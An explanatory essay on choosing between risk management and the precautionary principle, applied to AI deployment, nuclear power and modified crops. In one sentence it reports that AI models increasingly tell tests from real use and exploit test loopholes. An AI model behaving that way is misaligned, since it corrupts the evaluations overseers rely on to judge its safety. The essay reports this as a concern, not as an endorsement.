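# Precaution or risk management for systemic risk from AI deployment

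## How risk management and precaution differ

Risk management and the precautionary principle are two ways of deciding whether an activity that might cause harm should go ahead. Under risk management, the decision-maker estimates how likely and how large the gains and losses would be, proceeds if the balance is good enough, and tries to make the losses less likely or smaller. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to let the activity proceed, and in the stricter versions the people who want to proceed must first show that it is safe. Regulators developed much of both approaches for factories, chemicals and pollution. The same choice now arises over the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI), when a developer puts a system into real use.

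### A cost-benefit calculation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, does this for an imaginary chemical plant.

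An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The regulator puts a money value on preventing each of these, from £1,336,800 for a death down to £300 for a slight injury, in 2003 prices. The total is about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. Multiplying the loss by that chance gives £9,283, the average benefit of removing the danger.

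HSE then weights the comparison in favour of safety. A company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and HSE thinks the ratio is unlikely to exceed ten for an accident of this kind. Spending up to about £93,000 might therefore be reasonable, which is well above the price of a £50,000 device that removed the danger but far below that of a £1 million one.

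The result is only as accurate as its inputs, and HSE warns that some may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely as the engineers thought, the ceiling would rise to nearly £280,000. HSE also does not let a company use the calculation to defend an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering.

The company has other options besides removing the danger. It can limit how much explosive material it keeps on site, which caps the loss. It can buy insurance, so that premiums from many plants cover the losses when one explodes. It can monitor temperature and pressure and stop the process when they rise. After a smaller accident it can repair the damage and reopen.

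Insurance, monitoring and repair work only under certain conditions. An insurer stays solvent only if its customers don't all suffer large losses in the same year. Monitoring helps only if problems develop slowly enough for operators to respond, and repair is possible only if the failure leaves something to repair. Much of the case for treating some AI deployments differently depends on whether these conditions hold.

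### The Rio and Wingspread formulations

Precaution is harder to define than risk management. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle, and the two most often quoted texts set quite different requirements.

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much for what it would achieve, or because the damage would be minor. The principle does not assign the burden of proof. An official could put a rough guess for the probability into a calculation like HSE's, act on the result, and comply fully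 with the principle.

The other text came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 participants there, including scientists, lawyers and environmental activists. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike Rio, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also adds a provision absent from Rio, that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof, not the public.

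The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a firm wants to sell a new solvent, and the only two studies of its effect on the liver disagree. The solvent goes on sale if critics must prove that it is harmful, but stays off the market if the firm must prove that it is safe. The Rio Declaration leaves the burden where it is. It only stops the government from using the need for a third study as a reason to delay an affordable step, such as requiring gloves and a warning label.

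The Wingspread participants went further because they thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving which product had harmed them. Critics answer that the precautionary principle would stop almost everything. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle, A Retrospective* (2018) records that two former heads of the American government's office for reviewing regulations called the principle paralysing and compared it to a unicorn.

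The critics have a point about the wording. Nearly every activity raises some threat of harm, no finite series of tests can prove harmlessness, and withholding a useful product, such as a vaccine, also leads to deaths. The Wingspread statement requires examining alternatives, including no action, but it gives no method for choosing when every alternative carries a threat.

European practice lies between the two texts. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats precaution as part of risk management, for cases in which scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Measures must be proportionate, follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as evidence comes in. The Commission does not aim for zero risk. It considers a total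 ban disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, describes different rules for who bears the burden of proof. For most goods on the European market, consumers have to demonstrate the danger. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Countries that require approval before sale treat such products as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show that they are safe. For other products, the authorities may shift the burden to the business case by case, but not as a general rule. A new headache pill therefore needs proof of safety before it is sold, while a new chair does not. Few people find this inconsistent, and a society can use both rules as long as it has some way of deciding which activities each one covers.

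### The distinctions that sort one case from another

The first question about an activity is whether the probabilities of its outcomes are known. If they are, the activity involves *risk* in the narrow sense; if not, it involves *uncertainty*. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, while a hiker who eats an unfamiliar mushroom faces uncertainty. HSE could begin its calculation only because someone had supplied the figure of 1 in 100,000. A new technology may have no accident record from which to derive such a figure.

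With AI, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Testing before release has become less reliable because AI models are now more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. This weakens the estimates used in risk management and makes the proof of safety required by Wingspread harder to produce.

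Harms also differ in how far they spread. A *local* harm affects only those it first reaches, whereas *systemic* risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a large part of a system or strikes it all at once. A burst pipe that floods one kitchen does local harm, while a burst main that leaves a city without water does systemic harm. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Its usage varies, as Bengio and colleagues apply it to the ways AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, and the European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition.

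Whether people can undo a harm is separate from how far it spreads. A wrong entry in a bank account is *reversible* because the bank can correct it, while burning the only copy of a family photograph is *irreversible*. A fatal fall from a ladder is irreversible but local, and a night-long blackout across a country is systemic but reversible. NECSI, an American institute that studies complex systems, would reverse the burden of proof only for suspected severe harm on a global scale. The harm it has in mind is ruin, a loss from which the affected system cannot recover.

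The remaining distinction is between *independent* failures, which have nothing to do with one another, and *correlated* failures, which tend to occur together. Ten colleagues who each oversleep now and then will rarely all be late on the same morning, but they will all be late if they take the same train and it is cancelled. The cancellation is a *common shock*, a single event that affects many people at once because they share something.

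### Models, instances and agents

AI products share many components. Most widely used systems are built on *foundation models*, a term from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the *system* around it, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components.

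Once training ends, the weights are a computer file, and copying that file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. The provider loads the same file onto many machines, and each machine answers requests from different users. Each running copy is called an *instance*. Thousands of instances with the same weights can work at the same time on unrelated jobs, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice.

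The economics also favour this. A developer can recover the cost of such a model only if people use it repeatedly, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. Because few organisations can afford to build one, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI products will run on a small number of similar models that share security holes and fail in the same ways. Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, compare a fault in a foundation model to a faulty part fitted in many cars or aeroplanes.

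Shared weights can make AI instances fail together. If 1,000 instances each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain serious error on a given day, and the errors are independent, about 10 instances fail on a typical day and more than 30 almost never fail on the same day. If the error instead comes from one flaw in the shared weights, and an outside event such as an unusual date format triggers it in every instance on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other 99.

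The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, so a calculation that multiplies probability by loss, as HSE's does, gives the same result for both. A company with enough spare staff to cover 30 failures could handle the first pattern but not the second.

Real instances fall somewhere between these extremes. They receive different inputs and instructions, and because they produce text partly by chance, two of them may answer the same question differently. Creel and her co-authors write that such uniformity "is not inevitable" and that researchers still need to find out how far similar training data leads to uniform failures in products built from a model.

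Many instances now work as *agents*, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending an email, changing a file or placing an order. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, see this as the important difference from earlier systems, because an agent directly affects its surroundings and the other systems to which it connects. If a chatbot recommends a mistaken payment, a person can still notice the mistake before paying, but an agent can send the money before anyone notices.

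The safeguards they recommend for agents belong mostly to risk management. Developers should give an agent no more access than its task needs, watch it while it runs, and remain able to interrupt it. They add that some of these practices are much better established than others, and that those for systems of several agents are still being researched.

Developers and governments that use risk management weigh the probable gains from deploying an AI system against the probable losses, while those that take a precautionary approach hold the system back until someone has shown that it is safe. The choice between the two approaches depends on attitudes to risk and on facts about the deployment, which may include whether thousands of copies of one model run at once or whether a large part of an economy depends on a single supplier.

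## The 2014 argument that precaution is for risks of ruin

The proposal to reserve precaution for risks of ruin comes from a working paper by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events, Rupert Read is a philosopher, Raphael Douady is a mathematician, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam worked at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI). They tried to define when the precautionary principle should settle a decision, and concluded that genetically modified crops call for precaution but small amounts of nuclear power do not.

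Under their version of the principle, if people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. This is at least as demanding as the Wingspread statement, but it applies far less often, because the possible harm must be systemic and must amount to irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They think precaution can still matter for lesser harms, and give the example of cigarettes, against which there was a precautionary case long before there was proof. For these harms, a regulator may balance precaution against other considerations.

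### Ruin as an absorbing barrier

A gambler who loses all his money has to stop playing, so he can't win it back as he might after losing only half. In probability theory, a state that a process can enter but never leave, such as extinction for a species, is an *absorbing barrier*.

Average gains can hide such a barrier. Suppose a bet adds 10 per cent to the gambler's money 99 times in 100 and takes all of it the other time. He gains 8.9 per cent a round on average, so if he judges the bet by its average outcome, he will take it every time. If 1,000 gamblers do this for 500 rounds, only six or seven are likely to have any money left.

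Taleb and colleagues leave private gamblers to their own preferences. Their concern is with officials, who place the bet on behalf of a whole society. A table in the paper contrasts the two approaches, and its main rows are these:

| Risk management | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Local harm | Systemic ruin |
| Recoverable | Irreversible |
| Independent factors | Interconnected factors |
| Thin tails | Fat tails |
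| Weigh costs and benefits | Avoid at all costs |
| Rely on evidence | Act before the evidence |
| Bottom-up tinkering | Top-down engineering |
| Evolved | Human-made |

The rows sometimes conflict. A large meteor strike is neither engineered nor human-made, yet it can cause irreversible destruction across the planet, and the paper mentions meteors in connection with mass extinctions. A suspension bridge is human-made and engineered from the top down, but its collapse is local. So the last two rows work better as rough warning signs than as conditions for applying the principle.

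The test also differs from the Rio Declaration and the European Commission's policy, which both apply precaution where the science is uncertain. Taleb and colleagues apply precaution to possible global ruin even when the probability is known exactly. They reserve risk management for cases with known probabilities and bounded gains and losses.

### Repeated exposure

Anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once, they argue, will have an equally good reason to accept it the next time, and the risks then accumulate until ruin is certain. The paper gives this argument in words, but the arithmetic is short. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*. The chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin at some point along the way is:

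1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 1 per cent after 100 exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after about 46,050. At one exposure a day, 10,000 exposures take about 27 years and 46,050 take about 126 years.

Taleb made the same point about smoking to the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, saying that one has to judge the whole activity rather than a single instance of it. The pleasure of one cigarette may well outweigh its danger, but hardly anyone smokes only one.

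The formula assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that it starts at 1 per cent and halves with each exposure, because the people in charge learn from experience. The successive risks of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on add up to 2 per cent, and the chance of ever being ruined cannot exceed that sum. It is about 1.99 per cent, however long the exposures continue. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, call ruin "a statistical certainty" if the ruinous action continues, and give the example of someone who keeps jumping off a two-storey building. Their claim holds if the jumper does nothing to make later jumps safer.

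For independent exposures, ruin is certain only if the separate risks add up to infinity. They do if the risk is constant, and also if it falls slowly enough, for example from 1 per cent to a half of 1 per cent, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. In that example, however, the chance of ruin would take more than 10²⁹ exposures to reach 50 per cent. Insurers also benefit from a falling risk. In the standard actuarial model, a company that charges more than it expects to pay out has some chance of surviving for ever, because its reserves grow and each year's claims threaten it less.

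A society could also ration its exposures to risks of ruin. A lifetime limit of 1 per cent on the total risk would allow 100 exposures at 1 in 10,000 each. Taleb and colleagues doubt that anyone would stop there, since the reasons for the hundredth exposure would also justify the next. Whether they are right depends on how well governments keep to limits, which the formula does not measure.

### Fat tails and the four quadrants

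The paper proposes recognising a potentially ruinous activity in advance by how its losses vary in size. Body weight has *thin tails*, so nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has *fat tails*, so one person can own more than the poorest two billion together. When losses have thin tails, the damage is spread over many events, as with heart attacks, where no single day accounts for 99 per cent of the year's total. The largest event may cause most of the damage when losses have fat tails.

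The paper has an exact condition for this. Take *n* independent losses from the same distribution, and let Sₙ be their sum and Mₙ the largest of them. The distribution has fat tails if:

P(Sₙ > x) / P(Mₙ > x) → 1 as x → ∞

When losses have fat tails, an enormous total almost always comes from a single enormous loss. Suppose two factories each suffer a loss of at least £1 million, and each loss exceeds £x million with probability 1/x. When the two together exceed £10 million, one of them alone exceeds £10 million in 78 per cent of cases. For totals above £1 billion, the share is over 99 per cent. If the losses instead follow the exponential distribution, which has thin tails, and average £1 million each, the share is only 18 per cent at £10 million and falls towards zero at higher totals.

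Past records are a poor guide to the worst case when tails are fat. Taleb gave Walker the example of company size. Firms with sales above 10 million average about 15 million, and firms with sales above 100 million average about 150 million, so there is no typical large firm. Human age is different, since someone who reaches 100 can expect only about two more years. Taleb would assume fat tails unless knowledge of the process rules them out, as biology rules out people five kilometres tall. A quiet period cannot rule them out, because long quiet periods are also normal in fat-tailed processes.

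The paper attributes fat tails in human affairs mainly to interdependence. Many small, independent effects tend to cancel out, a result statisticians call the central limit theorem. But connected parts can pass a shock along, each making it worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms had become more dependent on one another, but the data since the 1980s looked stable, so people who relied on that data missed the danger.

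The 2014 paper's claim that interdependence raises the probability of ruin "ultimately to the point of certainty" is too strong. An insurance pool is a form of interdependence, and it normally makes its members safer. Dependence also does not always produce a fat tail in the strict sense. If 1,000 copies of a program share a flaw that can stop them all on the same day, that worst case becomes far more likely, but the number of failures still cannot exceed 1,000. The damage has a fat tail only if those failures can set off further losses elsewhere.

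The authors combine the two kinds of tail with two kinds of exposure:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle |

Crossing the road belongs in the first quadrant. Moving the clocks forward in spring would fit in the second, because a whole country loses an hour's sleep but little else. A speculator who stakes only his own fortune on volatile shares is in the third.

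The fourth quadrant covers more than ruin as the paper defines it, because the grid does not separate reversible from irreversible harm. The 2008 crisis was systemic, and the paper uses financial crises as examples of fat tails, but the crisis did not end the world economy. Requiring precaution for the whole fourth quadrant would extend the principle to much of modern finance. Limiting precaution to irreversible ruin fits the rest of the paper better, but a regulator would then need a test for irreversibility, which the grid does not contain.

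An activity can also change quadrants as it grows, because anything fragile suffers more from one large shock than from many small ones of the same total size. A ten-metre fall, for example, does a person far more than ten times the harm of a one-metre fall. The authors therefore accept some activities on a small scale that they would restrict on a large one. They also recommend spreading exposure over many unrelated sources, so that no single mistake can destroy everything.

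### The infinite-harm step

Taleb and colleagues make a further argument, which is meant to apply even to a single exposure. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. On this measure, a flood that costs a town £10 million a year for three years does £30 million of harm. Ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They assume all gains are finite, so no gain could justify even the smallest chance of ruin.

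The total is infinite only if the thing destroyed would otherwise have lasted for ever, and the argument about repeated exposure gives a reason to doubt that it would. If civilisation already faces a constant 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ending from other causes, it would last another 10,000 years on average. Destroying it now would mean losing 10,000 years of its value, a huge but finite loss. Gains can be permanent as well. Eradicating smallpox saves lives every year with no end date, so a method that makes ruin infinitely bad would make eradication infinitely good.

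The step also rules out far too much. Almost any action could conceivably lead to global ruin, including opening a power station, running a vaccination programme and banning power stations. The expected harm is infinite whether the chance of ruin is 1 in 10³⁰ or 1 in 2. The calculation therefore cannot rank these actions, and it rules out precautions along with the activities they are supposed to prevent.

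Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero". They point out that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, which makes more than 10²⁴ variations. If these were independent trials, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of ruin per variation is below about 3 in 10²⁴. This is a good reason to ignore the risk from scratching one's nose, but an infinite harm multiplied by 3 in 10²⁴ is still infinite. To treat the risk as zero, Taleb and colleagues need a threshold below which a probability no longer counts, and they do not give one.

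Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a principle that could set the probability threshold below which a risk can safely be ignored. The worse the possible failure, the lower the threshold. In the simplest version, the threshold falls in proportion to the loss, so a regulator who ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million would ignore a loss a million times larger only if its probability were below 1 in a billion. This works only for finite losses, because an infinite loss would push the threshold to zero.

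Putting a finite value on harm can still justify a great deal of caution. At the value HSE puts on preventing one death, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected cost of about £1.1 trillion, without counting future generations. Few projects are worth that much, but one worth £2 trillion would pass this test, and Taleb and colleagues would still reject it. Treating the harm as infinite rules out any such tradeoff, but the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, suggested that the principle could usefully be put in terms of tradeoffs.

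The step resembles Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. The authors deny any connection, and their project page lists a separate note titled "Why the PP has nothing to do with Pascal's wager".

### Paralysis and the absence of evidence

The usual objection is that nothing is completely safe, so a precautionary person could not even cross the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people do not cross blindfolded, and that a pedestrian's mistake does not make everyone else step in front of a car. Others may learn from it. In their view, innovation has advanced through mistakes that stayed small, and their principle forbids only those that could destroy the whole system. This is a good answer for local harms, and it covers most everyday examples.

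The 2014 argument does not deal with far-fetched stories of global ruin. Read excludes these in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* by requiring a real possibility, not just a logical one. Read and Burnham ask for a "sane possibility" of catastrophe. Both are thresholds without numbers, and reasonable people may disagree about which possibilities meet them.

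Read also concedes that staying at home forever would be unprecautious, because the lack of exercise is harmful, and says one has to ask what is precautious "on balance". He denies that this brings back cost-benefit analysis in any deep sense, because people make most decisions by judgement rather than calculation. But weighing what is precautious on balance still means comparing one danger with another, with or without numbers.

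The paper's argument about evidence is stronger. A clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver has a five in six chance of surviving, so surviving doesn't prove that the game is safe. For a hazard with a constant annual risk, ten years without ruin excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 26 per cent a year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 years without ruin, and if ruin did occur, the evidence would come too late to use.

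Controlled tests do not fully solve the problem, because they cannot reproduce every condition of real use. The paper lists medical treatments, among them thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, whose serious harms doctors recognised only after widespread use. Most of those harms were local, as the paper acknowledges, and the manufacturers could withdraw the drugs. A test still has value if it would probably have revealed the harm, and a long series of well-designed tests that find no harm should lower the estimate of risk.

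They also argue that doubts about a forecast should make people more careful. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and ruin lies five standard deviations below the average, which gives it a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true spread is a quarter wider than forecast, ruin lies only four standard deviations away, and its probability rises to about 1 in 32,000. The wider spread also makes very good outcomes more likely, but someone who is already ruined cannot benefit from them. When tails are fat, the probability of ruin is much higher to begin with, and similar uncertainty raises it by more in absolute terms.

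### Whether connectivity can show that a risk is systemic

Precaution has to operate before anyone knows exactly what might go wrong. Taleb and colleagues therefore claim that scientists can robustly determine whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing the specific danger. If this were correct, regulators could sort technologies into quadrants using a diagram of who is linked to whom.

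A diagram of connections shows where a harm could travel, but not whether it will. The same flights carry people with influenza and people with broken legs, but only the influenza can spread to other passengers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* makes a related point about domain-dependent risk, using the example of a pandemic that combines a highly infectious virus, global travel and the lack of a vaccine. A vaccine would reduce the risk even if the flights stayed the same.

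Connectivity also does not show whether a system can recover from harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) draws together definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Those definitions emphasise that a harm may be long-lasting or irreversible, as well as large in scale and able to cascade through complex interactions. A network map covers at most some of these features. Judged by connectivity alone, a café's new coffee machine might seem to call for global precaution, because the café has a card reader linked to banks all over the world.

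Even so, a map can help exclude dangers. If no route leads out of a sealed laboratory, and no other site shares its equipment or suppliers, a failure there will probably stay local. If there are routes, someone has to find out what could move along them, how quickly, and whether anyone could stop it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which criticises estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, calls for this kind of inquiry into pathways. Such work takes time, and for a new technology it may never be complete. The 2014 paper has a case for provisional caution in the meantime, but a provisional restriction needs less justification than a finding that the risk is one of ruin.

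The idea of connectivity may be most useful for designing remedies. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers and separations that keep a shock from spreading, so that people can experiment freely and their failures cause only local losses. Where separation works, ordinary risk management can replace precaution. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new safeguard, which may have side effects nobody foresees.

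### Rules that do without infinities

Philosophers and lawyers have written narrower rules that give priority to catastrophes without treating any loss as infinite. One starting point is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose one policy yields between 5 and 10 units of benefit, and another between −1,000 and 50. Maximin selects the first, because its worst case of 5 is better than −1,000. The rule doesn't require estimating probabilities or multiplying outcomes by them.

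Maximin is much too timid as a rule for all decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Under maximin, he should take the New York job because the plane to Chicago might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic. The Chicago job fails these conditions, because airlines have accident records and the applicant cares a lot about the better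 job. The condition about gains is hard to meet for any technology that might cure fatal diseases, because a patient who will die without the cure cares very much about it. When that condition is not met, Gardiner's principle does not apply, but the 2014 rule would still forbid the technology if it carried a genuine risk of ruin.

Daniel Steel gives precaution a wider role but requires it to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he asks that a precaution be consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it. Suppose the rule is to restrict anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. If banning a pesticide could plausibly lead to a catastrophic famine, the rule would forbid the ban too, and regulators would need another measure. Among the measures that pass this test, efficiency favours the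 one with lower costs and side effects. The consistency requirement addresses cases where both an activity and its prohibition might lead to ruin, so that treating ruin as infinite harm gives no answer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the general precautionary principle, proposed a version for catastrophic harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). His version lets regulators take special measures when the worst case would be catastrophic and they cannot assign reliable probabilities to it, much as a household buys insurance. Regulators must still consider the costs of these measures and whether the measures create other catastrophic risks.

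Taleb and colleagues, citing a 2003 article by Sunstein, complain that he fails to distinguish thin tails from fat tails and local harm from global ruin. The 2006 version already singles out catastrophes, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether costs should count. The disagreement has not eased with time. Taleb told Walker that Sunstein had treated Covid-19, whose cases multiply, like a risk whose cases add up.

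All of these rules are compatible with the distinction between ruin and recoverable harm. A regulator could use the 2014 paper to decide which dangers deserve special treatment, and Steel's or Sunstein's rule to decide what to do about them. Some catastrophic risks would then remain acceptable if preventing them required too great a sacrifice, which Taleb and colleagues would reject.

### What the authors have said about AI

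Walker asked Taleb whether precaution would apply if AI came close to improving itself by automating AI research. Taleb replied, "I have problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution." He saw no reason to stop AI, and said that robots could not climb stairs and that people could shut down their computers. Some robots could already climb stairs by then. Walker answered that most people who worry about AI do not regard robotics as the obstacle. Taleb said that if AI did turn out to improve itself, that would be the time to worry and impose constraints, but he would not constrain research in advance.

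This agrees with his position on crops, where he opposes releasing modified organisms into nature but not studying them in a laboratory. It fits less well with the paper's warning that evidence of ruin comes too late. Waiting is safe only if people would see self-improvement early enough to act on it. In February 2026, Taleb discussed AI as a danger to investors in an interview with Natalia Kniazhevich, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*. He expected bankruptcies among software companies and advised investors to hedge, which is risk management.

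Read is more alarmed. In the summary of a talk, *What is to be done?*, he doubts that anyone will build a genuine superintelligence, and calls AI "immensely dangerous" because it is not intelligent. He thinks it could make accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology more likely, and he considers it insane to leave AI largely unregulated. He does not apply the 2014 test or say whether AI meets the conditions for ruin.

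NECSI's listed policy statements on the precautionary principle include one on climate models and a reply to a reviewer of the 2014 paper. Others have applied the paper's test to AI, but we found no first-hand statement in which Bar-Yam does so.

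## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues are stricter about genetically modified crops than about nuclear power, even though a meltdown is far more frightening than a field of corn. Their verdicts depend much more on how far a harm can spread than on how bad a single accident is.

### Nuclear power and the question of quantity

Taleb and colleagues accept that meltdowns, radiation releases and nuclear waste can do great harm. But scientists have studied these dangers extensively, and an accident at a local plant would do much less than global damage. Officials can therefore weigh the costs and benefits, much as HSE did for its imaginary chemical plant.

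The authors would worry about "an unseen risk" from large quantities of nuclear power and would apply the precautionary principle to them. They don't say how much is large, but they say officials should find the limit by direct analysis and make sure that the threats stay local.

The switch from one approach to the other follows from their point that one large shock does more harm than many small ones. A system recovers from damage only if the damage stays below some threshold. The authors similarly exempt antibiotics from precaution as long as their use stays local. This example is easier to follow than the nuclear one because resistant bacteria can pass from patient to patient.

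Building more nuclear reactors makes accidents more frequent, but it doesn't by itself turn a local harm into a global one. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and the accidents are independent. A country with one reactor would have a meltdown every 10,000 years on average, and a world with 400 reactors would have one every 25 years. Each accident would still contaminate one region and leave the rest of the world functioning.

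The danger changes in kind only if something links the reactors or their effects. A flaw in a common design might cause several meltdowns in the same week. Waste might also build up, and the authors point out that some of it stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. They don't analyze either possibility in detail, so their verdict on large-scale nuclear power is best read as a demand for further analysis. Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011.

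### The case against modified crops

A genetically modified crop carries genes that scientists have added or altered in a laboratory, for example to help it survive a weedkiller. The authors think such crops pose a systemic risk even in small amounts, because of how they spread, how farmers grow them and how scientists design them.

A modified plant can reproduce outside the farmer's control. If its pollen fertilises a wild relative, the new gene may pass into later generations, and nobody can then separate the modified plants from the wild ones. No one can stop the gene the way an operator can shut down a reactor. The authors therefore make no exemption for small-scale planting, since a few plants could in principle become many.

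Farmers also grow these crops as a *monoculture*, a single crop over a large area. In the United States in 2014, almost 90 per cent of corn and 94 per cent of soybeans were genetically modified. Corn goes into oil, starch, syrup and many processed foods, so a hidden effect on health could reach nearly everyone. Breeders can put one added gene into many varieties, so American farmers did not necessarily all plant the same variety, but a fault in that gene would affect every variety that carries it.

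Traditional breeders change plants gradually and in many places, and a harmful variety tends to die out where it first appears. The authors argue that a tomato given a fish gene skips this long process of selection, and companies can plant it widely at once. They compare it to a virus that jumps from animals to people, which may be unusually deadly because it did not evolve in human hosts.

This last argument confuses how a plant was made with how quickly it is released. A company could introduce a laboratory-made plant one valley at a time and watch what happened, or sell a conventionally bred plant across a continent within a few seasons. If the worry is that mistakes spread before anyone notices them, the pace of release matters however the plant was made.

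Supporters of modified crops say the crops could reduce hunger. The authors call this a deceitful argument and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and say that the United States converts more than 40 per cent of its corn into ethanol, enough grain to feed two-thirds of a billion people. Even if the authors are right about hunger, this only shows that the benefits are smaller than supporters claim, and under the authors' own rule the size of the benefits shouldn't matter.

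### The Irish potato famine

The paper includes a simplified diagram of the Irish potato famine to show how monoculture raises the risk of ruin. Farmers normally grow potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, which makes the new plants clones. According to an article from the teaching website Understanding Evolution, quoted by The Society Pages, Irish potatoes had so little genetic variation that a disease that could kill one plant could kill most of them.

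Potato blight, a disease caused by a fungus-like microbe, reached Europe in 1845. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) compared DNA from 11 dried nineteenth-century leaf samples with DNA from 15 modern strains of the microbe. They concluded that a single strain had caused the epidemic and had persisted for at least 50 years. Farmers had no chemicals to fight the blight and no resistant varieties. About one million people in Ireland died, and another million had to leave.

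Ireland at first lost a smaller share of its potatoes than Belgium. According to RTÉ's *Between two worlds*, Belgium lost almost 90 per cent of its crop in 1845 and Ireland about 30 per cent. But many Irish people had nothing else to eat. *Scurvy in the Great Irish Famine* gives an estimate that the poorest third of the population relied entirely on potatoes, which did not keep for more than ten months, so families could not store a good harvest to get through several bad ones. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* also attributes the scale of the disaster to social, economic and political conditions.

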